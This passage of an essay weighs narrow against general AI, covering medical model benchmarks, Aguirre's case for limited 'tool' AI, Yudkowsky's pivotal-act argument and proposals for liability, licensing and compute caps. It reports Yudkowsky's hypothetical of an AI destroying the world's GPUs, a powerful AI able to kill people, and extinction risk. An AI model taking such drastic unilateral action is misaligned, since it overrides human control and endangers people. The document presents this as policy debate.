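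In medicine, the results are mixed. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that general models consistently beat medical ones, and GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 39.2%. *BRIDGE* (2025) compared 95 models on clinical text, and the best medical model came 14th, though it beat several larger general ones. But *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) reports that medical models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were better than ChatGPT at assigning diagnosis codes. They were also much cheaper to run than GPT-5, which cost over $40 for 1,514 cases. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist models often did better on the kind of medical image they had trained on, while general models were a reasonable choice for rare kinds.

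Most of these comparisons don't separate the effect of specialisation from the effect of size, because the specialists tend to be much smaller. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, predicts that a thousand narrow networks would beat one general system with the same data and computing power. That may be true, but buyers rarely get to choose between the two on equal terms, because a company that can sell a general model to everyone can afford to spend far more on it than a hospital supplier can spend on a specialist.

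The strongest recent evidence for specialised systems comes from *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), in which 149 practising doctors compared answers to real clinical questions without knowing which system had written them. The doctors preferred OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, to Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on all five criteria. For accuracy, the share of comparisons OpenEvidence won was 25 percentage points higher than the share it lost.

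OpenEvidence had some advantages. The questions came from its own users, it sent out the survey, and about half of the doctors had accounts with it. But it also came out ahead, by smaller margins, among doctors without accounts and on questions from an outside benchmark. Feng and colleagues attribute its lead to careful engineering and customisation for a particular group of users. They compared finished products, so their result doesn't show how general the model inside OpenEvidence is, and a specialised product can win customers without being narrow in any way that matters for alignment.

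AlphaFold and the systems that drive cars are better examples of specialized systems that have lasted. AlphaFold learned from protein sequences and measured structures, which ordinary text can't replace. According to *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. A car has to react within a fraction of a second, so a very large language model is poorly suited to driving even if it can interpret the road.

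The accounts department has neither of these reasons to buy a specialist model. Invoices and emails are text, which general models read well, and a delay of a few seconds does no harm. Frontier developers are not making specialists for it, and *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) found only weak signs of specialisation among their models.

The market already supports narrow systems for jobs with unusual data, strict time limits or a huge volume of identical work. For ordinary office work, firms will probably keep choosing general models unless prices change.

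### Almost everything people want

Aguirre argues that people could get almost everything they hope for from AI by building "tools" instead of AGI. These tools include superhuman narrow systems, general systems that only answer questions, and general systems that are no better than people. His claim could therefore be true even if narrow systems alone were not enough.

His main argument is that human experts already exist. Nuclear physicists, for example, can do more with better tools, so he sees no need for an artificial physicist. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size, with further fine-tuning, might be enough to power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". Nobody can check this forecast, because developers went on to build much stronger models.

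Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases would take longer, and calls this a real drawback. He expects tools to displace a great many workers over years, so governments would probably have to provide some form of basic income. Tools would also help fraudsters and help companies hold people's attention. He is unsure whether society could manage all this.

Aguirre says that if AGI has some great benefit that tools can't provide, people can wait until they know how to build it safely, and almost everyone will still enjoy that benefit. A disaster caused by rushing might be permanent.

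"Almost everyone" is an overstatement if the wait is long. About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million would die during a ten-year delay, or 7.5% of a population of 8 billion. If AGI would have prevented all of those deaths, the delay would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. If AGI would have prevented a tenth of them, the threshold would be 0.75 points. This counts only people alive today, and including future generations would strengthen the case for waiting. People who think the risk is tiny, or that cures are close, can reasonably disagree with Aguirre even if they accept his reasoning.

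He also doesn't want AI to replace most workers. He cites economic modelling in which wages rise as AI takes over more parts of people's jobs, then collapse once it has taken over too many. He hopes to stop automating before the collapse, with people still doing the rest. He therefore sees the clerk who handles the disputed invoices as a benefit of limited AI, whereas a firm that wanted to close its accounts department would find the system inadequate because it still needed her.

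### Pivotal acts

In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that limited systems would not be enough, because they would not stop somebody else from building an AI that kills everyone. He compares a weak, safe system to a sponge, which is also very safe but does nothing to stop a competitor. Even if the leading developer builds only weak systems, he argues, others will keep improving theirs. He guesses that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five more will be able to.

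He concludes that somebody must use AI for a "pivotal act", one very large task that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and offers it only as a slight overestimate of the power an AI would need. An AI with that much power could also kill people, so its safety would have to come from alignment rather than weakness.

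Yudkowsky thinks no harmlessly weak AI could carry out a pivotal act, because changing the world that much against the wishes of capable opponents takes a lot of power. If a task needed only a little power, people could probably do it already without AI. He also makes the red-car argument, that the abilities needed for such a task would work for tasks nobody wants the AI to do.

An AI ability can be impressive without being pivotal. *Pivotal act*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, gives the example of dramatic progress in proving theorems, since it is unclear how anyone would use it for a pivotal act. AI made that sort of progress in 2026, and the proofs did nothing to stop anyone from training a stronger model.

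### Does one developer have to do it alone?

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if a single developer has to protect the world with its own AI. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* agrees with his explanation of why nobody has found a weak pivotal act but rejects the idea that one institution has to act alone. Many institutions could reach the same outcome together, each doing a part that would not be enough by itself. The essay argues that this would be safer than one company planning to do everything, because of how other companies and armed forces might react to such a plan, but acknowledges that the coordination would be very difficult.

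Limited AI could help with a shared effort of this kind. For example, one narrow system could search satellite images for undeclared data centres, and another could look for false entries in chip makers' sales records. Neither system could stop a dangerous project itself, but a government could use their reports to do so. The government's power would come from law and agreements between states, so the AI would need little of its own.

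Yudkowsky replies that restraint by the powerful only delays AGI, because chips and algorithms keep improving, and weaker and weaker groups will eventually be able to build it unless progress in both stops worldwide. That is a serious problem for any permanent ban, but a delay would be valuable if researchers used it to learn how to align more powerful systems.

Limited systems might speed up alignment research. Rice's wiki counts it as a pivotal act to solve the full alignment problem faster than people could, so the disagreement is partly about how much of the research a limited system can do. If a system did half of a safety team's work ten times faster and none of the other half, the project would take 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, making it about 1.8 times faster.

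But if developers of dangerous AI got the same speed-up, the safety team would be no more likely to finish first. Limited systems therefore help most with work that is useful mainly for safety, such as searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. They will probably help less with finding a new approach to alignment, because no program can check such an approach the way Lean checks a proof. Somebody has to judge whether it will still work on systems more capable than any yet built.

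Yudkowsky's objection seems right about limited systems on their own. They might still be enough if governments also restrict more dangerous systems, so whether limited AI is enough depends on politics as well as engineering.

### Rules that would change the incentives

*How to not build AGI*, another chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, proposes making the safer kinds of AI the cheaper choice, partly through the strict liability described earlier. Narrow systems would be exempt from that liability.

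In the invented cost example, suppose strict liability adds an expected $0.5 million to the cost of each task the general model does, and nothing to a specialist's cost. The general model would then cost 500 + 0.6*n*, so specialists would be cheaper up to 1,250 tasks instead of 556. If the expected liability reached $0.9 million per task, specialists would be cheaper for any number of tasks.

A court would need to know which systems count as narrow. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define a narrow system as one that its developers specifically designed and trained for a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. A chess engine clearly qualifies. A bookkeeping product built on a general model might seem to qualify if the court looked only at what customers can ask it to do, but not if the court looked at the model. The rule would encourage genuinely narrow systems only if courts looked at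 the model, because developers could otherwise escape strict liability by restricting what customers can ask a general model to do.

The same appendixes propose licensing rules that get stricter as a system combines more of the three properties:

| Strong in | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing |
| One | Possibly get approval for a safety case before release, depending on risk and use |
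| Two | Register before training, then get approval for a safety case and independent audits before release |
| All three | Get a safety plan approved before training, then guarantee a limited risk of major harm before release |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. GPT-4 is in the second row in the appendixes' examples because it was general but neither autonomous nor expert-level. The leading agents of 2026 would probably be in the last row, so the rules would apply to products firms already depend on.

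Aguirre also proposes hard limits on computation of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train an AI system and 10²⁰ per second to run one. He considers these enforceable because only a few companies can make the necessary chips, and the chips could report how much work they do or stop when a licence expires. The training total for a distilled model would include the training of the larger model it was distilled from, so a developer could not evade the limit by training an enormous model and selling only small copies. Aguirre accepts that the limits would become harder to enforce as chips got cheaper, and might have to fall as algorithms improved.

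A limit on computation restricts generality only indirectly. It would hardly affect a system like AlphaFold, and a developer could still build a very general model just below the limit. Under a more direct rule, regulators would approve a system for stated tasks only, much as they approve a medicine for particular illnesses. A supplier that wanted its bookkeeping system to negotiate with customers would have to apply again. This would reward developers for leaving out abilities they couldn't sell, but regulators would have to define thousands of tasks, and firms would lose much of the flexibility that makes general models attractive.

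No law or international agreement in force in late 2026 appears to limit how general an AI system may be. The European Union's AI Act, which comes closest, defines general-purpose models partly by their "significant generality" and requires their developers to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the Act presumes pose a systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the government has since rescinded it.

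The European rules make general models somewhat more expensive to develop, but they don't make narrow systems the easier choice for every buyer. The Act's rules for high-risk uses depend on what a system is used for, not how general it is. Once those rules take effect, a narrow program that ranks job applicants will face all of them, while a firm that uses a general model to draft its emails will face none of them.
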